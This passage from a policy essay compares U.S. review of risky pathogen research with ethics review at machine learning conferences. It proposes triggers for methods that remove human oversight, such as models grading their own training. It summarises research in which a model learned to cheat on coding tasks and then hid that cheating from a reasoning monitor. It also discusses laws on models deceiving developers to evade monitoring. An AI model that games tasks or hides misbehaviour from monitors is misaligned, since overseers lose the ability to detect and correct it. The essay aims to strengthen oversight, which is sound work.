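The number of projects flagged then rose sharply. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced in June that the agency was terminating or suspending dangerous gain-of-function projects under the executive order. Scientists had until 30 June, less than two weeks, to report any work of theirs that met the new definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. NIH also searched its own grants. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, reported that NIH suspended more than 40 and that a letter from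 its deputy director listed 172 more for possible suspension.

The number of projects identified has grown more than tenfold since P3CO because the definition widened and officials applied it differently, not because scientists started that many more dangerous experiments. Staff at the NIH institute for infectious diseases first identified projects that might qualify, then shortened the list by judging which ones were really dangerous. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces NIH's statement that the staff had done this "inappropriately" and that the deputy director ordered them to submit the full list.

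The Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 tuberculosis grants among those suspended, many of them for basic studies of how the bacterium works. In September 2026, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reported objections that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended antibody research did not directly involve a pathogen. About 40 projects were still on hold.

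The three referrals came from funders screening their own portfolios under a narrow definition, while the 40 suspensions came from applying a broad definition when nobody was allowed to use scientific judgement to narrow the results. Neither number measures how much dangerous research there is.

### Why so little?

In *Why Has Not There Been More Research of Concern?* (2014), Brian Rappert asked why these numbers were so low. Funders, journals and universities had all set up procedures for identifying dual-use research but had found hardly any. Rappert looked for reasons in the procedures as well as in the science they were meant to screen.

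The simplest explanation is that dangerous research is rare, which is surely true of most of biology. NIH supports roughly 50,000 grants, so even the 212 or so projects it suspended or listed in 2025 would be about 0.4% of them. Few scientists want to make a virus more contagious, and fewer have the high-security laboratory to do it.

Reviewers might also find little because the rules discourage people from proposing risky work. A scientist who doesn't want to wait months for a panel's decision can choose a weakened strain or study a harmless relative of the virus. This would be a success for the rules, but it leaves almost no record, since no agency counts unwritten proposals. The same scientist may also drop a useful and fairly safe experiment because it is hard to classify.

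Poor detection is the explanation with the best-documented cases. NIH funded both H5N1 projects without anyone considering whether the results should be published. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised P3CO because officials had never defined "reasonably anticipated", the phrase used to decide which projects went to the panel. Two programme officers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same proposal without either breaking a rule.

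The best-known case involves EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed part of an NIH grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. NIH decided the experiments didn't need the department's review. As a precaution, it required EcoHealth to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

NIH said in 2021 that mice infected with an altered virus had become sicker than those infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this immediately. EcoHealth disputed that. NIH also said the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the virus that causes Covid-19 to have become it. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

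NIH had roughly foreseen what might go wrong in this case and had set a numerical threshold to detect it. The safeguard failed because it relied on the researchers to report their own result promptly, not because the threshold was badly chosen, and a wider definition of dangerous research wouldn't have fixed that. The power to audit investigators' statements is closer to a remedy, but it covers only what they declare about a proposal, not the laboratory's data.

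On this evidence, dangerous research is probably rare and review was also poor at finding it, so the number of referrals is almost useless as a measure of how well the system works. Three referrals in five years could mean that officials missed one project or twenty. Auditing projects that nobody flagged would help to show which, so the provision for checking up to a quarter of the "no" answers may be the most informative part of the 2026 policy.

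### Too weak or too vague?

Many virologists thought the older system was strict enough. In early 2023, as the government considered changing it, more than 150 of them signed *Virology under the Microscope*, a commentary that defended gain-of-function methods as a source of vaccines and treatments. They pointed out virologists already work under many layers of safety rules and warned that further restrictions could leave the world less prepared for the next pandemic. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH policy official, told a Senate committee that US oversight had been evolving as new threats emerged.

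Other scientists thought the rules had too many gaps. According to a summary from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, one group that reviewed the 2024 policy called the earlier restrictions "insufficient to ensure safety and security". The group welcomed the new policy because it set concrete rules about when high-risk work could go ahead. The record of what reviews have caught mostly supports these critics. Laboratory safety rules, however many there are, don't determine whether an experiment should take place.

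The 2026 policy has divided even people who wanted stricter rules. Lipsitch cautiously supported the executive order in 2025, but SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes him as saying that the resulting policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials carry it out. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, went further and said she thought the aim was to chill infectious disease research in general.

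ASPR, the federal office for health preparedness, says on its web page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the new policy replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with a single clear standard. It adds that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research, and that every participant will now be accountable.

The single standard is simpler than the several it replaced, but at least as subjective. Under the 2012 policy, scientists also had to predict harm, but only for 15 agents. Now nearly every microbiologist has to, and those who get it wrong could lose funding for five years. A broad trigger is the right answer to the SARS problem, since nobody can list a pathogen before knowing about it. But it works badly when the penalties are heavy and the boundary is unclear, because careful scientists will then either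 refer everything to the board or avoid the subject.

Either response would cause problems. If all of the roughly 212 projects from 2025 went to the board in one year, it would have to decide on about four a week, with a full assessment of risks and benefits for each. Agencies could prevent much of this by publishing worked examples, such as a tuberculosis study that needs no review and a flu study that does.

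ASM, the main professional society for American microbiologists, objects to both the ban and its wording. In a statement quoted by CIDRAP, it warned that shutting down the broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, saw some merit in holding foreign laboratories to American standards, but for domestic research he would rather the government spend money on safer facilities and better training.

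## What carries over from pathogen review to machine learning?

Nobody knows how many dangerous experiments pathogen review has missed, so its record doesn't justify copying the whole system. But parts of it address known weaknesses in how machine learning conferences review risk. The table compares the US policy of July 2026 with current practice at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

| | Pathogen research | Machine learning papers |
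|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Any of seven outcomes of an experiment, if the consequences could be serious | A reviewer's ethics flag |
| When it happens | Before funding, then throughout the project | After the work is finished, and often after a preprint |
| Who judges | Investigator, institution, funder and a national board | Authors, volunteer reviewers and program chairs, with advice from ethics reviewers |
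| What they can stop | Federal funding, and any experiment that depends on it | Publication at that conference |
| How many cases arrive | About 212 projects that NIH suspended or listed in 2025 | About 65,800 submissions in one round of the three conferences |
| Who falls outside | Organisations without federal money, and most purely computational work | Anyone who doesn't submit a paper |

### What the conferences lack

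A biologist can check a planned experiment against a list of effects, such as making a microbe easier to spread, that doesn't name particular microbes. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification using annotated sequences* (Godbold, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) reports that Britain's three largest funders of life science research check every proposal for the same seven effects, whatever the organism. The keyword searches at NeurIPS are closer to the old American list of 15 agents, since neither can catch something new.

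When a review happens matters as much as what triggers it. A funder of pathogen research can require a weakened strain before anyone has grown the dangerous one, whereas machine learning conference reviewers usually first learn about a project when the finished paper is submitted.

Conferences do impose penalties for other offences. In 2026, ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because they belonged to 398 reviewers who had broken its rules on using language models (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). That year, ICLR used software to look for references to publications that didn't exist. The software raised many false alarms, so at least three people checked each flagged paper, and the chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference.

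A conference can screen nearly 20,000 papers for nonexistent references and act on what it finds. There is no similar penalty for leaving out an obvious risk, and one would be harder to apply fairly because people can reasonably disagree about whether a risk was obvious, whereas anyone can check whether a reference exists. Rejecting a paper also doesn't stop anyone from using the method, while a biologist who loses a grant may have to stop the experiment.

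### Weaknesses they share

Both systems start with researchers' judgement of their own work, which can be honest and still wrong. The Australian scientists who made the lethal mousepox virus called the result a complete surprise, but Godbold and colleagues cite a later argument that the available evidence had "fully predicted" it. Under the 2026 policy, the national board can at least audit some of the researchers' "no" answers. The conferences' rules don't appear to allow for such audits.

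The thresholds are vague in both fields. US biologists have to decide whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood", and NeurIPS authors have to decide whether there is a direct path from their method to a harmful application. Officials can also reach different decisions about similar work. NIH decided that EcoHealth Alliance's coronavirus experiments didn't need special review, while DARPA, the US military's research agency, turned down a proposal from the same organisation for similar research. DARPA may have had other reasons, so this is only weak evidence that the agencies disagreed about risk.

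Neither pathogen review nor machine learning impact statements cover much private work. Under pathogen review, a university with federal money must report its privately funded experiments of concern, but a company with no federal grants doesn't have to report anything. Machine learning conferences don't have even the kind of reporting requirement that applies to universities.

### The number of papers

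arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). It also received almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited how many papers each person could submit, but it still received about 42,000 that month (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*).

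Those totals include physics, mathematics and other fields. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to a blog post by Avasthi (2026).

The conferences' own submission counts better indicate the load on reviewers. NeurIPS (2025) had 21,575 submissions, ICML (2026) had 24,661 and ICLR (2026) had 19,525 valid ones. The total is 65,761, which counts some papers twice because authors resubmit rejected work.

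If a new trigger flagged 1% of these papers, reviewers would have about 660 cases, roughly three times the number of pathogen projects that NIH suspended or listed in 2025. That looks manageable across three conferences, since NeurIPS alone had 641 ethics reviewers in 2025, who could read about 3,200 papers at five each. A trigger that flagged 10% would produce about 6,600 cases and probably overwhelm reviewers. ICML would struggle even at 1%, because its share would be about 250 papers, nearly all that its 56 ethics reviewers could read.

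These estimates are based on brief comments like those ethics reviewers write now. The national board for pathogens has up to 90 days to study a full assessment of each project's risks and benefits. Nobody could do that for hundreds of conference papers between submission and decision, and qualified people are already scarce. In explaining its 2027 policies, ICLR calls the need for many experts the fundamental challenge of expert review.

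### Where the analogy breaks down

A pathogen can stay in a freezer while officials decide what to do about it, but a training method is usually a few pages of description and some code, both of which may already be online when review begins.

It is also possible to intervene after a dangerous biological method is published, because a reader still needs a laboratory and materials to use it. In June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for one such intervention, mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. The 2026 policy's exemption for most computational work also depends on the fact that someone must still turn a design into an organism.

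The gap between reading about a method and using it is much smaller for a training method than for pathogen research. A reader needs a model and enough computing power, which many people have for ordinary purposes. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest versions of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts how two master's students at Brown University then replicated and published a version, partly to show that withholding it was futile.

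A method may also cause harm only at a scale its inventors never reach. The mousepox team saw the danger in its own mice, but Hao and colleagues tested Coconut, which replaces written reasoning with vectors, on the small model GPT-2. It hardly matters if nobody can follow how that model solves a school maths problem, but it would be a serious problem if nobody could follow the reasoning of a model that manages a company's accounts.

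Some faults are too rare to appear reliably in a small test. Suppose a method causes a serious error in one of every 1,000 answers. A team that carefully checks 500 answers has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of finding none, and a reviewer who looked only at the team's experiments would then see no problem. A company whose model gives a million answers can expect about 1,000 such errors.

Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a paper by the family of methods likely to follow it. For example, some critics of OpenAI's caution had argued that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer for use in disinformation, but later research began to make it easier to steer. The recommendation is sensible for capability methods, though reviewers would have to speculate in a way that ICML does not require of authors.

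The largest difference is funding. Most academic biologists need grants, so a funder can prevent an experiment by refusing to pay for it. No public funder had to approve the month of computing that Meta's agents used to improve a search system. A conference can only refuse to publish a paper, which won't deter a company that doesn't care about publishing. Strict review might also persuade some companies to keep their methods secret.

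### Should AI research have dual-use review?

Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research with harmful uses helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have made the discovery themselves, or if they lack the skill to apply it. The attackers who gain most have the skill to use the method but not to invent it. Defenders gain if the paper helps them find a remedy that works and is easy to spread.

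Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the maker can usually write a fix within weeks and many computers install it automatically. AI misuse is often harder to fix because it exploits ordinary human habits. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software update cannot change people's habit of recognising one another by voice.

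Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good for security in "a significant fraction of cases". They deliberately left out benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress, so their conclusion is not a general argument for secrecy. They also rejected the excuse that another team would soon publish the same work. Researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do, because otherwise every team could make the same excuse.

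Their conclusion is about misuse and doesn't carry over easily to oversight. In an appendix, they suggest their framework could also cover unintended harm, with careless users taking the place of attackers. But the first careless user of a training method may be the company that invented it. Keeping the method secret doesn't protect anyone from that company's models, and it prevents outsiders from testing them the way Shao and colleagues tested the published Absolute Zero models. The case for publishing a method is therefore stronger when the danger is that it weakens oversight than when the danger is misuse.

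Recent proposals for dual-use review of AI mostly concern its use in biology and other sciences. *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* (2024), a literature review, reports that the idea of extending dual-use rules to more research gained support during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that AI-enabled biological research should be assessed before it begins and reviewed continually afterwards. Reviewers would consider what the model can do, what it is for and whether a safer alternative exists.

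For AI systems that carry out research themselves, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends dual-use review by institutions and mandatory human approval of high-risk experiments. It also warns that broadly suppressing these capabilities could hold back medicine, and that too much secrecy can obstruct independent safety research.

Avasthi objects to filters more generally. She complains that arXiv's new limit ties the amount of science that enters the record to the time its volunteer moderators have, even though AI lets people do research much faster. Compulsory risk review would have the same effect if every paper had to wait for it, which is another reason for a narrow trigger.

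### Could a trigger cover weaker oversight?

A rule like the 2012 one, which required a risk of direct misuse, would not cover the self-grading method, because that method weakens oversight even when every user is honest. The 2026 pathogen policy is a better model because it covers a more contagious virus that could cause an uncontrolled outbreak, whether somebody releases it deliberately or it escapes by accident.

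AI policy offers a partial precedent. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes that "dual-use" had no standard definition for AI capabilities, and borrows one from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order defined dangerous models by what they could do, such as making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. Its examples also included evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

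Officials have therefore already written a loss of oversight into a definition based on effects. But they were describing what a finished model can do, while a conference has to judge a method that its authors may have tried only on a model too weak to deceive anyone. A trigger for methods could read as follows:

*A method needs review if it removes a point at which people read, choose, rate or approve what goes into or comes out of a model, and its authors have not shown another good way to find the faults that people could have caught there.*

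The self-grading method meets both conditions, but a self-taught board-game program doesn't, because anyone can see who won. Absolute Zero would need review because, although Python checks the answers, nobody checks what the model practises. Coconut would also need review without evidence that people can reliably interpret the vectors.

The first condition is easier to apply than the pathogen rules in one respect. Biologists have to predict whether an altered virus will spread more easily, while machine learning researchers already know whether anyone reads the answers during training. The second condition is still somewhat vague, because reviewers could disagree about whether having two people grade 500 answers is a good enough substitute.

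The wording may also be too broad. Machine learning often replaces human work, so a program that labels photographs could meet the first condition. Its authors could meet the second by reporting how often the labels were right, but somebody would still have to read that report. Organisers could apply the wording to a few hundred old papers to see whether it covers closer to 1% or 10% of them.

The wording would miss methods that weaken oversight gradually. If a model's written reasoning slowly becomes unreadable during training, authors could still truthfully say that people can look at it. Pathogen policy deals with such surprises by requiring investigators to stop work and report them. A conference cannot require this of authors once it has published their paper.

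## Which kinds of review would catch a method that removes oversight?

A trigger for reviewing methods that weaken oversight is useful only if somebody applies it while the team can still change its plans. One way to compare kinds of review is to put the same hypothetical project through each, including some that nobody has tried.

### The test case

A university group and a company plan to train a language model that writes its own tasks, answers them and grades its own answers. Until now, university staff chose the tasks, and paid raters read a sample of the answers. Under the new plan, nobody will do either. A research grant pays the staff, and the company supplies the computers. The two partners will first try the method on a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns). If it works, the company will use it on its next flagship model.

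The pilot is small. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, that the model processes. For 10 billion tokens, that gives:

6 × 7 billion × 10 billion = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

If the starting model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, its original training took another 8.4 × 10^22 operations. The total is still less than 1% of the 10^25-operation threshold in both European law and a recent American bill.

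A useful review would require the team to say who will find the faults that the staff and raters used to find. For example, two people could each read 500 tasks and their answers at each of five points in training. At five minutes per task, that would take about 417 hours, or ten weeks of one person's work. The team is honest but in a hurry, so it probably won't do this unless someone brings it up.

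### Before the grant money arrives

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires some researchers to discuss their project's possible effects on society before they can receive a grant. Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* traces the review to an email from the philosopher Debra Satz, who had pointed out that the boards that approve studies on people consider risks to those people but not to society.

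The review began in 2020. In a letter to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported that the review had since covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million in total (Stanford HAI, 2024).

Applicants write a statement about what could go wrong, who might suffer and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines then comments on the proposed remedies, asks questions and adds risks that the applicants missed. The applicants revise their plans in response. If the panel still thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, it tells the funder.

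The test case would go through this review if its grant came from a participating programme. The review happens early enough for the team to add ten weeks of reading to its budget before writing any code. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. The figure may be lower for machine learning, because a training run is easier to redo than an aircraft design, but a team that has already spent its money is unlikely to start again.

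The panel might not notice the problem, though. Loss of oversight is not on Stanford HAI's list of the most common risks in its projects. The listed risks were bias (80%), deliberate misuse (61%), worse inequality (60%), loss of privacy (45%), harm from errors in the tool (34%), the exclusion of affected communities (26%) and mistakes by users (23%).

The scholars who run the review also say it is more productive to examine a technology in a specific setting than by itself. This works well for a cancer test, where a panel can ask whether insurers would use the results to refuse claims. A general training method has no setting yet, so the panel would probably invent one, such as a school, and discuss what could go wrong there.

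One example in the letter is more encouraging. If researchers propose a tool to support doctors' decisions and promise that it will augment doctors rather than replace them, the panel might call that principle insufficient and ask how the design puts it into practice. A panel member who asks that could just as easily ask the test team what its staff will do once the model sets the tasks.

Some evidence suggests that the process affects research. In its first year, 58% of the researchers surveyed felt it had influenced the design of their project, although the sample was so small that the true share could be between 37% and 77%. One team building software to predict whether chemicals are toxic realised that somebody could use it to design poisons. The panel wanted stronger precautions than the team had offered, and the researchers later returned voluntarily for more advice.

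These are researchers' own impressions and a selected example, and nobody appears to have compared reviewed projects with similar unreviewed ones. The results still look better than the record of late review. Nishi and colleagues found changes to methods or procedures in only 17% of resubmitted papers, but they compared documents rather than relying on authors' reports, so the two percentages measure different things.

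The review takes time and needs experts from several fields. Stanford HAI suggests adding one or two people to a funder's existing panels, which may take less time than setting up separate ones. The test team could also avoid the review unintentionally if the company pays for the part of the project that removes the raters, because the grant proposal may then describe only a study of efficient training.

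### Risk sheets for safety papers

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a form called an x-risk sheet, which a team could fill in at any stage. The name refers to existential risks, which could permanently limit humanity's potential. Of the sheet's 15 questions, eight cover how the research would make advanced AI safer, six cover whether it also makes AI more capable, and the last leaves room for anything else.

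The sheets are meant for safety researchers. Hendrycks and Mazeika even suggest that capabilities researchers focus on the benefits of AI while safety researchers focus on reducing unlikely but extreme risks. Under that division of labour, the test team has no reason to fill in a sheet. A conference could still extend the sheets to everyone.

| Question, shortened | The test team's honest answer | How the sheet treats it |
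|---|---|---|
| Which contributing factors does the work improve, such as inspection, transparency or separation of duties? | None | No place to report that the method makes one worse |
| Does the approach depend strongly on expert supervision or human reliability? | No | In its favour |
| Does it trade off against capabilities or economic value? | No | In its favour |
| How could it hasten general capabilities or existential risks? | It lets models improve without human tasks or ratings | The team has to write an answer |
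| Does it help with general goals, such as self-supervised learning or recursive self-improvement? | Yes | Against it |

The second question gives the wrong result. Hendrycks and Mazeika included it because a safety technique that relies on people never making mistakes will eventually fail. That warning is sensible for safety techniques, but here the team gets a better answer by removing its raters.

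The first question could catch the problem if it also covered which factors the work makes worse. One factor is "separation of duties", which means that no agent can control or misuse a system alone. The test method makes one model the examiner, student and marker, so the team would find it hard to overlook this factor.

The sheets also include a useful way to weigh safety against capability. A more capable model often does better on safety measures even when no one has worked on safety. For example, more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at spotting unusual images. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to measure both effects and show that safety improved by more than the extra capability would explain.

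Suppose the test team's old model got 20 of 100 answers wrong and people found 15 of those errors. The new model gets 16 wrong, but people find only 8. The team could truthfully report fewer errors, although the number of undetected errors has risen from 5 to 8. Undetected errors are what matter for oversight, and a team that measures only accuracy will not see that they have increased.

No published study appears to have tested whether filling in a sheet changes anyone's research. Hendrycks and Mazeika completed several for existing papers, and some of their answers are frank. For a project on teaching game-playing agents to behave morally, they wrote that the team had made text generation faster, which "contributes to general capabilities research". They treated this as minor because similar tools already existed. The test team could use the same excuse, since other groups also train models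 on their own output.

### A question about the missing check

A conference could ask about the missing check directly, in its checklist:

*Does your method remove or reduce a point at which people read, choose, rate or approve a model's training data or outputs? If so, which one, how would you find the faults that people could have found there, and how many outputs did people read?*

This is only a proposal. The test team would have to answer yes, because its staff no longer choose tasks and its raters no longer read answers. Reviewers would see a short justification beside the paper. They could ask that people read some of the stored tasks and answers before publication, though it would be too late to change the training.

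There is reason to think the wording would help. Most authors at the music conference with detailed ethics guidelines wrote about the topics those guidelines listed, and two of the researchers Deng and colleagues interviewed identified new risks when given specific prompts.

The main danger is a rote reply, such as "The model's grades agree with human preferences on standard benchmarks." Such agreement doesn't replace the raters, because a benchmark contains questions that somebody has already written, while the model in training invents new ones. Asking for the number of items the team read makes bluffing harder, because a team that read nothing would have to write zero, and a reviewer could see that immediately.

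False alarms could be a bigger problem. Suppose a conference gets 20,000 papers, and 200 of them describe methods that remove a check without a good replacement. If the question leads reviewers to flag 80% of those 200 and 5% of the rest, they will flag 160 papers correctly and 990 wrongly. About 86% of the flags would be mistakes. The total of 1,150 would be roughly four times as many papers as ICML's ethics reviewers could read.

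Ordinary reviewers could handle most of these cases by reading the answer, much as they check whether a paper reports its margins of error. Ethics reviewers would then see only papers whose authors removed a check without offering a substitute. If the paper was rejected anyway, requiring the team to disclose earlier flags, as Nishi and colleagues propose, would prevent it from quietly dropping its promise to read a sample when resubmitting.

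### Letting a language model suggest harms

Authors who can't think of any harms could use one of several tools that ask a language model for suggestions. One of these, *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), shows people news about relevant AI failures and suggests possible harms while they design an application. In a study with 42 people, participants became better at identifying harms without help after using it.

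That is direct evidence that the tool affects what people imagine, which most kinds of review lack. But the participants were designing applications, and they said the tool encouraged them to focus on the people who would use the product. The test team needs to think instead about its own staff, who will no longer read anything. A general tool might well list bias, misinformation and misuse, since those harms dominate published impact statements.

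In 2024, NeurIPS tried a related tool, a language model that checked authors' answers to the conference's checklist before they submitted. Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, report that authors used it on 234 papers. More than 70% of survey respondents found it useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. But authors could get better assessments by inventing justifications, which the tool had no way to check.

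A tool might perform much better if its designers gave it the specific question about checks. Who grades the answers is already in the team's own description of the method, so the model would only have to identify what is missing. Nobody seems to have tested this, but researchers could do so easily by running the tool on old papers, such as those on self-rewarding models and Absolute Zero, and counting how often it identified the check that each method removed.

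Such a tool is only advisory, so the team could ignore its suggestions or never open it. If using it became compulsory, some authors would paste its suggestions into their papers without thinking about them. Their statements would be better even though they had done no more than before, which would add to the false sense of security that worried Prunkl and colleagues.

### A test before and after

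Authors could also measure how a method affects oversight. In a monitorability test, researchers arrange for a model to misbehave in known ways, then measure how often a person or another model notices the misbehavior from what the first model writes. Authors would run this test before and after applying the new method and report both results.

Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers of the largest models publish such results and consider them when deciding how to train and release a model. No major machine learning conference requires authors to do this, so in the test case it would happen only if the team volunteered or the company insisted.

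*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, shows what such a test can detect. The researchers studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the systematic cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when they trained the model to avoid reasoning that looked bad to the monitor, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Training a model to pass a monitorability test may therefore make the test useless for detecting misbehavior.

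The test needs enough faults to distinguish a real drop from chance. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 faults before the new training and 80 of 100 afterwards. That ten-point drop is about twice its standard error (roughly five points), so it might be mostly chance. With 400 faults in each test, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the same drop would be clear. Researchers also have to keep the false alarm rate constant, because a monitor can catch more faults just by flagging more cases.

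The test would suit Coconut, which replaces readable reasoning with vectors, better than it suits the test case. The team's model still reasons in words, so a monitor might catch as many faults as before. If so, the team would pass and could truthfully report that its method had no measurable effect on monitorability. But this would only show that people could find faults if they looked, which nobody does under the new plan.

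A better test would cover the team's whole procedure. The team could slip 100 bad tasks and wrong grades into the training data and count how many its normal procedure finds. If staff and raters used to find 60 and the new procedure finds none, oversight has clearly weakened. This test would add some work and delay for a company but might be too much for a small academic group, so a conference could let such a group just read 500 answers instead.

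### Inside the company

Several large AI companies have safety frameworks, in which they promise to take precautions once a model becomes dangerous enough. The frameworks cover automated AI research because a model that can improve AI by itself might make progress too fast for people to control. Companies revise the frameworks often, but the 2025 versions show how the thresholds for taking precautions work.

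OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, relative to how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be that major improvements take a fifth as long as they did in 2024, for several months. OpenAI promised safeguards before it deploys a "High" model. For a "Critical" model, it promised them during development as well.

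Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 set its first threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 set one threshold at a model that could replace any Google team working to improve AI, at a similar cost. The framework also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its research thresholds. Reviewing internal use matters because a company can use a model to train its successor for months before any customer sees the first model.

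The test team's pilot would not come near any of these thresholds, because a model with 7 billion parameters that writes maths problems can't do an engineer's job. The flagship model might reach one, but the company's safety staff would then test what the finished model can do. They could do that thoroughly without learning that nobody had read its training tasks.

Outside measurements of AI research have the same limitation. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) describes a November 2026 estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research and development. This is important evidence about speed, but it doesn't show which checks people dropped to achieve it. Faster progress also leaves less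 time for reading.

Frameworks can change what a company does. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons. But the company wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided the outcome, and it was free to change the rule later. A framework could catch the test case if it also required a review whenever a team removes human raters or readable reasoning from training. The review could remain confidential, so companies would accept it more readily than a conference rule that exposed their methods.

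### What the law covers

Laws can cover private work that is never submitted to a conference. But the European Union's AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product goes on the market, so the pilot would fall outside the Act.

The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk would probably apply to a company's flagship model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The company would have to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It would also have to document the model's training methods and main design choices, and regulators could request those documents. An official who read them could notice that the model had graded itself during training.

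The accompanying code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, lists loss of control among the risks to assess. This brings EU law closer to covering the test case than any conference rule. But it applies only after the team has shown that the method works on a small model, and an official would have to notice, among many pages of design choices, that one of them removes a check on the model.

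California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report certain dangerous incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

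The Californian law would catch the test case only if the model did something alarming or the company chose to discuss the method in its assessments. The law also protects some employees who report serious dangers, so a worried member of the safety staff could alert the state. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, and in September 2026 they introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition includes any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

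The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new federal department had staff and rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that "advanced" means trained with 10^25 or more operations, so the pause would stop the flagship but not the pilot. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

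A review of plans before development could catch the test method in time for the flagship. The department would need to ask how the company intended to train the model and who would check the results. Its staff would also need enough technical knowledge to notice what was missing from the answer.

The pilot could violate a separate part of the bill. Reason reports that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, even for internal use. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions.

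A prosecutor could argue that a model automates part of AI research if it writes its own training tasks, and modifies its own functions if it learns from its own grades. The team could reply that people still designed the method, started the training and chose when to stop. Neither reading is absurd. The pilot is a small model that practises school maths, but the penalties go up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty" for companies.

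Reason objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The same objection applies to most safety rules, including those for dangerous pathogens, because they aim to prevent harm. Reason's complaint that the bill is vague is more convincing. The bill uses "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it, and its sponsors say that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. By that description, the trigger would cover the whole frontier of the industry.

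A review based on these traits could also miss a method that does weaken oversight. Coconut hides a model's reasoning in vectors, but it doesn't automate research, hack computers or design weapons. Reviewers would find it hard to tell whether it helps a model deceive people by studying a small model that solves school maths problems.

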